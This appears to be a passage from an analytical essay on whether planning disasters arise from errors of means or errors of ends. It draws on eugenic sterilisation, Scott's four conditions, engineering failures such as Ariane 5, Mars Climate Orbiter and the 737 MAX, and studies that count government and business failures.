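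Better science would have spared some of the victims. An honest examination of Carrie Buck's family would have removed the reason for sterilising her, so her case involved an error of means. But suppose officials had understood genetics perfectly and still wanted to eliminate hereditary disorders by deciding who could have children. They would have known that sterilising the sick achieves little and that they needed to sterilise healthy carriers too, about 200 for every person affected by the disorder above. Better genetics could have made the policy far worse if its end stayed the same, so the policy also involved an error of ends.

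The historical evidence gives little reason to think that officials would instead have given up once they saw how many people they would have to sterilise. Eugenics Archive's *Criticism of Eugenics* reports that American programmes continued after scientists had refuted the main eugenic claims, and that some of the geneticists who supplied the evidence against those claims still favoured eugenics in some form. Hermann Muller, for example, denounced the American movement but wanted to encourage people of high individual worth to have children.

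North Carolina carried out most of its roughly 7,600 eugenic sterilisations after the Second World War. The association with Nazi Germany, which Eugenics Archive credits with finally discrediting such programmes, therefore can't be the whole explanation. After the war, officials in North Carolina and Sweden could justify sterilisation on other grounds, such as the cost of welfare or the claim that someone would be a bad parent. Supporters who change their argument each time the evidence goes against it probably want the policy for some other reason.

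The harm was an error of ends if the aim was to stop "unfit" people from having children, but much of it was an error of means if the aim was a healthier population, because the genetics was false. People who had weighed the interests of those they sterilised, though, would have needed very strong evidence before operating, and the evidence was never strong. So I think the low value they put on these people was a larger cause than the bad science.

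### Scott's four conditions

The political scientist James C. Scott looked for a common pattern in such cases. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998) he studied planned disasters including Soviet collectivisation and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian villagers in the 1970s. He argued that the worst disasters combine four conditions:

1. The state simplifies nature and society so that officials can measure and manage them, for example with maps, censuses and standard names.
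2. Planners have what Scott calls a high-modernist ideology, an excessive confidence that science and technology can redesign human life.
3. An authoritarian state is willing and able to impose the design by force.
4. Civil society is too weak to resist.

The first two conditions produce the plan, and the other two let it go ahead. Scott thought simplified plans leave out practical local knowledge, such as what a farmer knows about her own soil. He also thought planned villages and farms work at all only because people quietly break the rules.

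The Aral Sea and the one-child policy fit this pattern well. Soviet planners reduced the sea to the ruble value of its water, and Song reduced families to a birth rate. The way the policies changed also gives some evidence for the fourth condition. Soviet scientists and writers spent years attacking the plan to divert Siberian rivers before the government stopped it, although Mikhail Gorbachev also thought it was a poor investment. In China, resistance in the countryside led the government in the mid-1980s to allow most rural couples a second child if the first was a girl.

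Sterilisation fits less well, because the United States and Sweden were democracies with courts and a free press. Scott could answer that a patient in a state institution faced something close to an authoritarian state, with nobody to defend her. That fairly describes Carrie Buck's position, but it stretches the third condition. Voters and judges had approved the law, so a majority imposed a bad end on a minority without a dictator.

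The main problem with using Scott's thesis to separate errors of means from errors of ends is that his cases mix bad goals with ignorance of local conditions. In German scientific forestry, one of his best examples, foresters in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species to get more timber. The first crop did well, but the second grew poorly because the foresters hadn't understood what the soil needed, which was an error of means. The plan also involved an error of ends, because villagers lost the grazing, firewood and medicinal plants that the old forest had supplied, and would have lost them even if the timber had grown perfectly. Scott's four conditions don't distinguish between these two errors.

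The economist Brad DeLong made a related criticism in a review of the book, arguing that Scott had largely repeated Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning. Hayek held that no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. If that's the real lesson, Scott's theory is about errors of means, which a planner with enough information could avoid. The anthropologist Tania Murray Li has questioned Scott's focus on the state, since missionaries, aid donors and other groups also draw up schemes to improve people's lives.

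A good reply to the first criticism is that errors of means and errors of ends often have the same origin. Officials who record only timber will both misunderstand the soil and forget the villagers. The experts on the Aral Sea made both errors when they compared farm income with the sea's tangible economic benefits. Their method left out the salt, which they could have investigated, and fishing families' attachment to their towns, which a better forecast would still have omitted.

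The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy. Scott advised planners to take small steps, prefer changes they can reverse, and leave room for surprises and for other people's inventiveness. Small steps help planners discover what they have misunderstood, but Soviet planners had decades of warning and kept irrigating. Reversible changes protect people against both kinds of error, because some of the harm can still be undone once the planners or their successors change their goals. Micklin and Aladin report in *Reclaiming the Aral Sea* that by 2007 the sea had shrunk to a tenth of its original size, but its northern part was recovering. Most of the people sterilised under eugenic laws could not have the procedure reversed.

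## Engineering disasters: wrong requirements or faulty execution

Governments rarely write down exactly what they want, so identifying a policy's intended end takes a lot of evidence. Engineers usually write a specification before they build a system, listing the requirements it has to meet. They can then check separately whether the system meets its specification (verification) and whether the specification was right for the people who will use the system or depend on it (validation).

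A GPS receiver that American soldiers used in Afghanistan shows how a product can pass verification and still be deadly. A soldier entered the coordinates for an air strike, noticed that the battery was low, changed it and pressed "Fire". The designers had made the receiver reset its coordinates to its own position after a battery change, so the soldier called the strike down on himself. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report from the US National Research Council, cites press accounts that three soldiers died. A test of the reset would have shown that it worked as designed. The report argues that the designers should have foreseen the danger and made the software reject any target too close to the receiver.

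The receiver's designers made a requirement error, a fault in what they specified the system to do. For a builder whose job is to meet the specification, the specification is the end, so a requirement error looks like an error of ends. Following the specification more closely doesn't correct it. If most engineering accidents began with requirement errors, engineers might seem to go wrong mainly by pursuing the wrong ends.

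### Evidence that requirements dominate

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, analysed 34 incidents involving control systems, the equipment that runs industrial machinery and plants. It assigned each incident's primary cause to a phase of the system's life. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) reprints the analysis unchanged from a 1995 edition, and FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the results.

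| Phase in which the primary cause arose | Share of the 34 incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

Specification was the largest category, but it contained only 15 of the 34 incidents (44%). Moving three of them to another category would have lowered the share by nine percentage points. HSE also wrote the booklet to raise awareness through case studies, so it may have picked incidents that taught a clear lesson. The 20% for later changes is hard to interpret, because a change to a plant can be wrongly specified or badly carried out.

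Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of these, 209 could have had significant or catastrophic effects, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. These came most often from documents that didn't match what the spacecraft needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software would interact with the rest of the system, while the other errors tended to arise in different ways. The comparison is useful because both kinds of error came from the same projects. But the engineers caught these errors before launch, and the ones that testing misses may be different.

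Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes in *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems* that almost all software-related accidents of the previous two decades came from flawed requirements. In one of her examples, a computer on a military aircraft kept the plane level by balancing the release of bombs and empty fuel tanks. It released them even when the plane was upside down, so they dented the wing and rolled off. In another, a test pilot in an F-16 on a runway commanded the landing gear to retract, and the computer raised it because nobody had required a check for whether the plane was on the ground.

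Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* examines five losses in detail, using the official investigations and, where those gave few details about the software, other sources.

| Spacecraft | What went wrong | Did the software meet its specification? |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 rocket | Guidance software from an older rocket shut down in flight. | Yes |
| Mars Polar Lander | The software probably mistook a jolt in the landing legs for touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres up. | Yes, but the software requirements omitted the false signals. |
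| Mars Climate Orbiter | Ground software gave thruster data in the wrong units. | Disputed |
| Milstar satellite | An engineer entered a wrong constant, and the satellite ended up in a useless orbit. | No |
| SOHO solar observatory | A revised command sequence lacked a necessary instruction, and controllers lost contact for four months. | Unclear |

Leveson concludes that in every case except perhaps Milstar, the software worked as required and the requirements were wrong. Her own details clearly support this only for Ariane 5 and the Mars Polar Lander, and even the lander is complicated. Its designers knew that the legs produced false signals and required the flight software to guard against a premature touchdown signal, but somebody left this out of the detailed software requirements. The SOHO engineer who revised the commands didn't know that he had to switch a function back on, although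 a colleague had sent the information by email. That could count as a missing requirement or as careless work.

Leveson also chose accidents in which software played some part, so her study is good evidence of how software contributes to accidents, but not of how often wrong requirements cause engineering accidents in general.

### The case against blaming requirements

*Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software Failures* (Johnson and Holloway, 2006) accepts that bad requirements cause accidents but argues that people blame them too readily, partly because of hindsight. After an accident, people may assume that the engineers would have fixed the problem if they had known about it, and conclude that they failed to identify a requirement. That reasoning would make almost every software accident a requirements error, since one can nearly always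 write a requirement afterwards that would have prevented it.

Johnson and Holloway also distrust the statistics. Vinter traced 24% of more than 1,000 bug reports from seven projects to requirements, while Beizer traced only 8% of more than 16,000 from software projects that the US government had funded. Johnson and Holloway doubt that requirements were so much better written on the government's projects. They think the gap arose because Vinter sorted his reports into nine broad classes and Beizer used several dozen narrower ones. Such figures shift easily even in their own paper, which gives HSE's share for requirements as 40%, next to separate shares for hardware failures and software bugs that don't match the published breakdown by phase.

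The main example is an engine failure on a Boeing 717 that had just left Launceston, Australia, in October 2002. The fuel flow to the right engine dropped to zero about three and a half minutes after the pilots applied full power, and the crew landed safely on the other engine. An electronic controller had cut the fuel after detecting faults on both of its channels, one of which was a backup.

On one channel, the programmers had filled unused memory with binary ones. Some of these bits had flipped to zeros, so the memory failed an automatic check. We could call this a requirement error, because the programmers were wrong about the conditions in which the memory would work. We could also call it a mistake in detailed design, since engineers usually decide the contents of unused memory at that stage. Or, if an earlier requirement said that the system had to tolerate flipped bits, we could say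 that the programmers violated it and the testers missed the violation.

The other channel had failed because heating and cooling had cracked the solder joints on its resistors. Both channels used the same type of resistor pack, so the backup had the same weakness. An investigator who concentrated on the memory requirement might never have noticed this. Nearly three weeks after the first failure, the same aircraft lost power in its left engine, apparently for much the same reasons. The manufacturer eventually changed the software, strengthened the resistor connections and improved the fault warnings, but none of these measures dealt with how engineers write requirements.

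Johnson and Holloway identify several fallacies in arguments that blame requirements:

- Engineers write requirements at the start of a project, so an analyst who traces a fault back that far may feel that he has found the root cause. Coming first doesn't make something the cause.
- When an accident report doesn't describe how the manufacturer wrote its requirements, readers may assume that it did so badly.
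- People repeat sweeping claims on authority. One analyst of the Ariane 5 accident wrote that requirement errors cause over 90% of failures in safety-critical systems, citing a study that he admitted had "become folklore".

Researchers who promote a method tend to claim that it would have prevented some famous accident. It's much easier to show that a method can detect a known fault than to show that engineers using it would have found the fault in time.

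The objection is convincing about the percentages, except that Vinter and Beizer counted bug reports, many of which presumably concerned harmless faults. If dangerous errors tend to have different origins, as Lutz found, requirement errors could make up a small share of all bugs and still cause a large share of accidents. Johnson and Holloway recognise that the bug surveys and their own study measure different things.

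Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* argues that the choice of a "root cause" depends on where the investigator stops looking. Her example is an American Airlines plane that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. A pilot wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo and typed R into the flight computer. R stood for Rozo on his chart but for a different beacon in the computer, so the plane turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven plausible explanations, including the pilot's haste, poor training, the design of the computer and the lack of an international standard for naming beacons. An investigator who wants someone to blame will probably stop at the pilot.

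The competence test avoids some of this trouble because we don't have to decide in which phase a fault arose. We hold the specification fixed and ask what a better builder would have done. Sturdier connections would have kept the engine controller's second channel working, and the engine would have kept running even if nobody had thought about the memory.

### How good the evidence is

A National Research Council committee agreed with Leveson about the pattern. It wrote that errors in identifying, recording and analysing requirements are by far the largest class of problems, followed by poor design for human users. It gave no count to support this ranking, which it described as well known among software engineers. For the related claim that coding mistakes rarely cause deaths, it cited one study of fatal accidents, in which bugs in the code accounted for only 3% of the failures attributed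 to software developers' mistakes.

The committee also said there was very little information on the most basic questions about software failures. Investigators can examine the fractured metal of a broken wing, but a software failure often leaves no comparable evidence because running a program rarely changes it. The manufacturer may be the only one with the expertise to investigate, and it may not want to publish its findings.

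Two of the committee's examples fit the pattern less clearly. Most reported security flaws come from mistakes in the code. A US regulator's study attributed 242 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to faulty software. In 192 of these, developers had introduced the defect while modifying existing software. We can't tell how many of those defects were requirement errors. Mistakes of this kind also contributed to the loss of a Mars probe.

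### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 and lost it in September 1999, when it entered the Martian atmosphere lower than planned. During the voyage, the spacecraft fired small thrusters to get rid of built-up rotation, and each firing slightly changed its path. Ground software calculated the size of these pushes so that navigators could allow for them, but it supplied the figures in pound-seconds instead of the metric newton-seconds the navigators needed.

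One pound-second is about 4.45 newton-seconds. If a firing delivered 10 pound-seconds, the true push was 44.5 newton-seconds, but the navigators' software treated it as 10 newton-seconds, so it underestimated every push by about 78%.

Accounts differ on who was at fault. NASA's official investigators apparently blamed the programmers, since they recommended training them to follow the interface specification, which defines the data one program passes to another. The journalist James Oberg claimed that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre in charge of the mission, had never specified the units. According to Leveson, the developers said they had reused software from an earlier mission, Mars Global Surveyor, and that its specification did require metric units. Because the new spacecraft had thrusters of a different size, they replaced the old thruster equation with one from the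 supplier. The old equation contained the 4.45 conversion factor, but its programmers hadn't labelled it clearly, and the new team didn't notice it.

The developers' account is the most detailed, and one reason to believe it is that it makes them look bad. If it's correct, a more competent builder given the same specification would have converted the units, and the spacecraft would probably have reached its orbit. The accident would then be an error of means for both the builder and NASA. It would also be a counterexample to Leveson's claim, because the software did not do what its specification required. If Oberg was right, the builder was not told which unit to use, though a careful builder would have asked.

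The team had other chances to catch the mistake. In acceptance testing, they compared the software's output with a hand calculation that contained the same error. File problems kept the navigators from using the thruster data for the first four months of the flight. Within a week of the files being fixed, the data showed signs that the software was underestimating the thrusters' pushes. The navigators reported discrepancies only informally and didn't make them clear to the project's managers.

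### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 exploded on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Its guidance software came from its predecessor, Ariane 4. One part of the program stored the rocket's horizontal velocity as a 16-bit integer, which can hold only a limited range of numbers. Ariane 4 could never exceed that range, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as quickly, and the number overflowed.

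The engineers had designed the guidance computer to shut itself down when it hit such an error, so that a backup could take over. This makes sense when hardware breaks at random, because the backup is probably still working. But the backup ran the same software and received the same number, so it shut down too. Without guidance, the rocket veered off course and broke up.

The calculation that overflowed had no purpose on Ariane 5. It was part of a function that aligned the guidance system before launch. The Ariane 4 engineers had kept this function running after lift-off so that they could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, and they had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and couldn't use the feature, but its engineers left it in because they were reluctant to change software that worked.

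The requirements for Ariane 5 did not include its trajectory. A more competent builder working from them would have made much the same guidance system, and a tester who checked the software against them would have had no reason to try the velocities that destroyed the rocket. Leveson reports that the partners had jointly agreed to leave the trajectory out and that the official investigation gave no reason for this. She also notes that the programming language made it easy to check whether a number was within range. A cautious programmer might have added that check without knowing about the new trajectory, so skill beyond what was needed to meet the specification could have prevented the accident despite the bad requirement.

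The loss of the Ariane 5 rocket was an error of ends for a builder who did only what the specification required, because following the old requirement perfectly led to the explosion. It was an error of means for the rocket's owners, who wanted to put satellites into orbit and falsely believed that software which had flown safely on one rocket would be safe on another. They could have discovered the problem by running the guidance software with simulated Ariane 5 flight data.

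### Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. In some steep manoeuvres, this made the nose rise more easily. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the tail to push the nose down, so that the plane would handle like the older models.

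MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle at which the wing met the air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was far too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing specified MCAS on the false assumption that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation as a familiar fault in the tail controls and respond within about four seconds. But a bad sensor also set off other alarms, which made the fault harder to recognise, and MCAS could activate again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing had evidence against its assumption before the crashes. According to the US House committee that investigated them, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

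Commercial goals helped the false assumptions persist. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per plane if regulators required such training. Drawing attention to MCAS as a new function might have led regulators to require the training, and Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

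Even a better programmer, given the same specification, would have written software that pushed the nose down when the sensor failed. Better execution would have corrected one other fault. Boeing's requirements called for a warning when the plane's two angle sensors disagreed, but a software mistake made the warning work only on planes with an optional display. A working warning might have helped mechanics find the bad sensor on the Lion Air plane, but it probably wouldn't have been enough for the pilots in the air, who didn't know that MCAS existed.

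To make the plane safe, Boeing had to change what MCAS was supposed to do. The revised function compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading and never pushes the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. The original MCAS was therefore an error of ends for the programmers, but mostly an error of means for Boeing, whose higher goal was presumably a safe plane that sold well. The crashes led regulators to ground the plane worldwide and cost the company billions of dollars, far more than simulator training would have.

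Boeing's motives are harder to excuse than those of the Ariane engineers. If managers understood the danger and accepted it to avoid a training requirement, they made an error of ends by giving too little weight to passengers' lives. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS. That deception can't count as part of a well-intentioned plan, even if most of the plane's designers expected it to be safe.

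### The builder's end and the client's end

Like the teacher in the dialect town, a builder with a bad specification can't fix the plan by working more skilfully. Most requirement errors are therefore errors of ends for the builder and errors of means for the client, who wanted a safe flight or a working factory and was wrong about what that required.

The research on requirements supports this reading, because the flaws it describes are mostly gaps in knowledge. The dangerous errors in Lutz's study came from incomplete documents and misunderstood interfaces. Leveson divides flawed requirements into wrong or incomplete assumptions about how a system works and situations the designers failed to provide for. Neither category covers clients who wanted something harmful. So even if HSE's 44% were exactly right, it would be evidence that clients and engineers often misunderstand what their goals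 require, but little evidence of how often people pursue bad goals.

Clients can still get their priorities wrong. When NASA put SOHO's project scientist in charge of managing the observatory, no manager clearly had the job of protecting the spacecraft. The official investigators concluded that this encouraged decisions that favoured scientific results over the spacecraft's safety. If the scientists underestimated the danger, they made an error of means. If they understood it and thought a few more observations were worth the risk, the fault was in how they weighed their ends, although losing contact with the spacecraft would also stop the observations.

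Better verification can catch a missing unit conversion, but a system that faithfully implements a bad requirement will still pass. To find the bad requirement, the builder has to know what the client wants the system for. The official investigators of the Mars Polar Lander thought that its software designers or reviewers might have noticed the missing requirement if they had known the reasons for the requirements they were given. Even good communication before construction won't reveal every requirement. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) describes how engineers keep discovering them after a system is in use. If the client treats the original specification as final, an ordinary gap in knowledge can become a lasting error of ends for everyone who has to follow that specification.

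## Which kind of error dominates when many failures are counted

Classifying even one disaster as an error of means or of ends takes a long argument about what the planners wanted, and totals in the software accident studies varied widely depending on who did the sorting. Several researchers have still collected failures in government and business and tried to identify their usual causes. Most blame poor design, management or forecasting, which suggests that errors of means dominate. But every collection has a rule for what counts as a failure, and a plan that did harm by achieving its aim rarely meets it.

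### Breakdowns in the American federal government

Paul Light, a scholar of public administration at New York University, studied 48 federal breakdowns in *Vision + Action = Faithful Execution* (2015). He asked fifteen questions about each case and assigned 357 causes in all, about seven per breakdown.

| Kind of cause | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 90 | 25% |
| Resources | 85 | 24% |
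| Culture | 73 | 20% |
| Structure | 63 | 18% |
| Leadership | 46 | 13% |

Light defines a breakdown as a failure to execute the laws, so a fault in policy appears in his table only if it contributed to bad execution. Policy's first place in the table therefore does not show that the goals were bad. None of the fifteen questions is about whether the goal was right. During the Second World War the federal government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, and Congress apologised for it in 1988. Officials did what the order required, so the internment itself would not be a breakdown by Light's definition, although bad management of the camps might be.

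Two critics complained in July 2014 that an earlier version of the study, which covered 41 failures, missed the most important ones. In *New Brookings Report on Government Failures Ignores Failed Social Programs*, Muhlhausen (2014) pointed out that Light took his cases from an index of news stories, which favoured shocks, scandals and cover-ups. Muhlhausen, then an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, wanted the list to include social programmes that had done badly in randomised trials. His main example was Head Start, a federal preschool programme for disadvantaged children. He reported that almost all its benefits disappeared by kindergarten, and that teachers judged children who had entered at age three to be less prepared in mathematics than children who had not attended.

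The other critic wrote for Downsizing Government, a website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation. *Paul Light on Government Failure* (2014) accepts that federal operations and oversight often fail but traces many of the 41 cases to the policies behind them. Light had treated the 2008 financial collapse as a failure of oversight, whereas the critic blamed the Federal Reserve's interest rates and federal housing subsidies for encouraging the risky lending. The critic also thought the confused emergency response to Hurricane Katrina mattered less than decades of policies that had encouraged people to live in low-lying parts of New Orleans.

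Even these critics mostly describe errors of means. Muhlhausen doesn't object to preparing poor children for school. The Cato writer doesn't object to treating sick veterans, but thinks markets would do it better than a federal health system. That writer's general preference for voluntary over coercive solutions is closer to a dispute about ends, since people can value freedom from compulsion for its own sake.

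### Projects that deliver without lasting effect

The Harvard scholar Matt Andrews also distrusted Light's sample, because it was small and mostly contained cases that a crisis had exposed. In *Successful Failure in Public Policy Work* (2021), he instead examined 999 ordinary projects that the World Bank had financed in more than 100 countries and that its evaluators had rated between 2016 and 2020. He combined two of their ratings, one for what a project had achieved by the time it ended and one for the risk that its results would not last, into a scale with four levels of success.

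| Level | What the project achieved | Share of projects that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some of the planned products, such as roads or training | 90% |
| 2 | Most of the products and some early results, such as farmers using the roads | 74% |
| 3 | Most of the early results and some wider effects | 30% |
| 4 | Results that evaluators expected to last and to solve or contain the original problem | 9% |

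The World Bank reports the 74% as its success rate. Andrews calls a project a "successful failure" if it reached level 2 or 3 but not level 4. Up to 65% of his sample fits this description. One example is a Ukrainian project that repaired a major highway between 2009 and 2014. Evaluators rated the outcome moderately satisfactory but doubted that anyone would maintain the road.

The 9% is the least certain figure in the table because it rests on what evaluators expected when a project closed, rather than on later measurements of its effect. The evaluators saw a high or significant risk in 48% of projects, a moderate risk in 37% and a low or negligible risk in 9%. The remaining projects had no rating. Andrews treats a moderate risk as a failure to reach level 4. If only high and significant risks count as failures, the share of successful failures drops from 65% to between 22% and 48%, depending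 on how many of those riskier projects had also done badly by the time they ended.

The Ukrainian planners succeeded if their end was a repaired highway, but if they wanted better transport for years to come, they made an error of means by not securing money for maintenance. In most successful failures, the finished product probably serves as a proxy target for the improvement that people wanted.

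Andrews's explanation suggests that some of these cases may involve errors of ends. Drawing on other research, he argues that officials fear blame, so they commit to products they can control rather than to uncertain long-term effects. Their organisations reward them for this, and voters and politicians also prefer quick results. An official who mainly wants a finished road on her record has a different end from the farmers who will use it. If she were more competent, she would finish more roads but not necessarily help the farmers. But Andrews did not test this explanation on the 999 projects, so we can't tell how many it fits.

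The World Bank's evaluators ask whether a project delivered what it promised, whether it did so efficiently, and whether it was an appropriate response to a relevant problem. Only the last question touches on goals, and the evaluators combine all three answers into a single rating, so a low score could mean a badly chosen goal or late delivery. Even harsh criticism of a project's design may not concern its goal. Evaluators thought that most activities in a failed conservation project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo should probably never have been planned, but this was because the state was too weak to carry them out.

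### Decisions that organisations abandon

Business researchers have an advantage because managers are easier to interview than government officials. In *Surprising but true*, Nutt (1999) studied 356 decisions by senior managers in the United States and Canada, about a quarter of them in public agencies. He interviewed the people involved, classified how they had made each decision, and followed it for two years. His main measure of success was whether the organisation used what it had decided on. For example, a merger counted as a success if the companies completed it, and a new computer system counted as a failure if staff kept using the old one.

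Nutt's best-known finding is that half the decisions failed. He also found large differences between four ways of setting a direction.

| How managers began | Share of decisions | Still in use after two years | In full use after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a ready-made idea | 37% | 56% | 42% |
| By analysing a problem | 26% | 55% | 44% |
| By setting an objective | 30% | 70% | 58% |
| By first showing others why they needed to act | 7% | 96% | 92% |

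Nutt's wording leaves it slightly unclear what the 56% and 55% are shares of; the table treats them as shares of all decisions in the row. The average of the last column, weighted by how often managers used each method, is 51%, so the claim that half of decisions fail depends on counting partial use as failure. Counting it as success lowers the failure rate to about 37%.

One of Nutt's cases shows how analysing a problem can lead managers to solve the wrong one. An Ohio state agency had a growing backlog of appeals over social security benefits. Its director and staff studied how they processed claims and decided to handle similar ones in batches, but the backlog kept growing until a claim took a year. The director then found the cause by chance. A loophole had accidentally made more people eligible, and the legislature closed it. Faster processing was the wrong end for the agency to pursue,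 but relative to the broader aim of running the benefit system properly, it was an error of means.

Nutt thought setting an objective worked better because people knew what result to look for and were free to find a method. A hospital chief executive facing lower payments from an insurer set a target for cutting costs, let each department decide how to meet it, and then negotiated successfully. This is some evidence that planners do better when they state their end clearly. But managers may be more likely to set objectives when they have time or the decision is easy, in which case the objective explains less of the success.

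Nutt's main measure of success has little to do with whether the organisation should have wanted the result. One of his cases was a company's decision to market infant formula in developing countries. The marketing was controversial because mothers could mix the powder with unsafe water or give up breastfeeding, and in 1981 the World Health Assembly adopted a code to restrict it. By Nutt's main measure, the decision was still a success if the company was carrying out its plan in full after two years. Nutt also gathered indicators of each decision's value, but his figure of one half is based on whether decisions were put to use.

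In a later book, *Why Decisions Fail*, Nutt (2002) drew on 400 decisions and estimated that two thirds of all decisions rest on failure-prone or questionable tactics. He also suggested that the true failure rate may be above one half, since organisations tend to cover up their failures.

### Forecasts of cost and use

The strongest numerical evidence for errors of means comes from transport projects, because their planners publish forecasts that can be compared with the results. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), by Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, compared estimated and actual costs for 258 projects in 20 countries. Nearly nine in ten cost more than planners had estimated when they decided to build. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

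The same researchers compared forecast and actual traffic for 210 projects in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005). Railways attracted on average about half the passengers that planners had predicted. Half of the road forecasts missed by more than 20%, but some were too high and others too low. A railway with average results, costing 45% more than planned and attracting 49% of the predicted passengers, would cost about three times as much per passenger as its planners promised.

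If planners sincerely believed these forecasts, their mistakes were simple errors of means. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues doubted that they did. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as planners learn, but actual costs repeatedly exceeded the estimates, which had not improved in 70 years. They concluded that promoters often understate costs deliberately to get projects approved. Such a promoter may still believe that the railway will benefit the public. The false forecast is then part of his method, and better forecasting software wouldn't correct it unless somebody else controlled the inputs.

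Some of the pattern could arise without dishonesty. Suppose many tunnels would each cost $100 million, and honest engineers estimate half at $80 million and half at $120 million. If the government builds only those estimated below $100 million, every tunnel it builds will run 25% over budget, although the engineers were right on average. This selection effect could persist for decades, because learning which tunnels went over budget doesn't by itself change how the government chooses the next ones. It is less convincing as an explanation of the whole gap, since an average railway overrun of 45% would require very large errors in the original estimates.

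These studies measure how often and by how much planners misjudge cost and use, but not whether a project should have been built. If a motorway opened on budget and carried the predicted traffic, its forecast would count as accurate even if the motorway destroyed a neighbourhood.

### Blunders in Britain

*The Blunders of Our Governments* (2013), by the political scientists Anthony King and Ivor Crewe, looks more broadly at what governments have done. King and Crewe define a blunder as a course of action that goes wrong largely or wholly through the government's own mistakes. It may fail completely to meet the government's objectives, meet them at a totally disproportionate cost, or meet them while causing significant damage that nobody intended or wanted. Their main evidence is a dozen British cases from about 1979 to 2010, including the poll tax, the mis-selling of private pensions and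 the Millennium Dome. They trace these partly to human errors such as groupthink and partly to faults in the system, such as the rapid turnover of ministers.

King and Crewe's definition of a blunder includes plans that reached their goal but caused collateral damage, as long as the damage was separate from the objective. The Soviet irrigation around the Aral Sea would qualify on that ground. They also distinguish blunders from judgement calls, on which sensible people can disagree, and many disputed choices of ends look like judgement calls when governments make them.

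Whether the poll tax was an error of means or of ends depends on how broadly we state its goal. In 1989 in Scotland and 1990 in England and Wales, the government replaced a local property tax with a charge that was the same for most adults in an area. Many people refused to pay, there were riots, and the government replaced the charge in 1993. If the goal was to make voters hold councils to account for their spending, the poll tax was an error of means, because another tax could have achieved that. If the goal was for a cleaner and a millionaire to pay the same, it was an error of ends judged by the cleaner's interests, because more efficient collection would have increased the burden on her.

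King and Crewe chose their cases because they were blunders, so we can't calculate a failure rate from them. Their cases also overlap with those in other collections. Nutt, for example, also uses the Millennium Dome, which should be counted only once.

### How the counts miss bad ends

We can test how well these collections would detect an error of ends by applying each researcher's recording rule to the law under which Virginia sterilised Carrie Buck.

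| Whose rule | How it would record the law |
|---|---|
| Light | Not a breakdown, because officials executed the law |
| Andrews | A success, if evaluators thought the problem relevant and expected the results to last |
| Nutt | A success, because doctors were still using the law in full two years later |
| Flyvbjerg | An accurate forecast, if the operations cost what officials had predicted |
| King and Crewe | Not a blunder, unless the harm to patients counts as collateral damage |

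The researchers wanted to know why governments and companies fail to do what they set out to do, and these rules suit that question. But the resulting totals aren't evidence that people seldom set out to do the wrong thing.

Official inquiries add to the problem because investigators tend to take a programme's goal as given. The government that appoints them usually still believes in the programme and wants to know why it went wrong. Light worked from the reports on each failure, so he probably inherited some of their assumptions. The Iraq Inquiry was a partial exception, since it examined whether Britain needed to go to war at all, but it too relied heavily on Britain's own objectives.

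Bad ends also take a long time to be recorded as failures. North Carolina agreed only in 2013 to compensate the people it had sterilised, more than three decades after it abolished its eugenics board. Until public opinion turns, a harmful policy that achieves its purpose looks like a success. A collection that begins in 2001 can therefore include last year's failed computer system but hardly any of the bad ends that will seem obvious in 2050.

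Counting cases can also give a different answer from adding up harm. Suppose that 99 plans fail through errors of means and kill 100 people each, while one plan kills a million people because its end was wrong. Errors of means then account for 99% of the cases but only about 1% of the deaths. Reversing the labels would reverse the conclusion. When a few disasters cause most of the harm, how those few are classified matters far more than how hundreds of smaller failures in a database are classified.

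### The case for undiscovered catastrophes

If people usually don't notice bad ends while pursuing them, we need another way to estimate how common they are. The philosopher Evan Williams offers one in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), where he argues that societies like the present-day United States are probably committing some great wrong without knowing it. He calls wrongdoing a moral catastrophe if it is serious, it happens on a large scale, and many people share responsibility for it. Harm counts as serious if it is closer to death or slavery than to insult.

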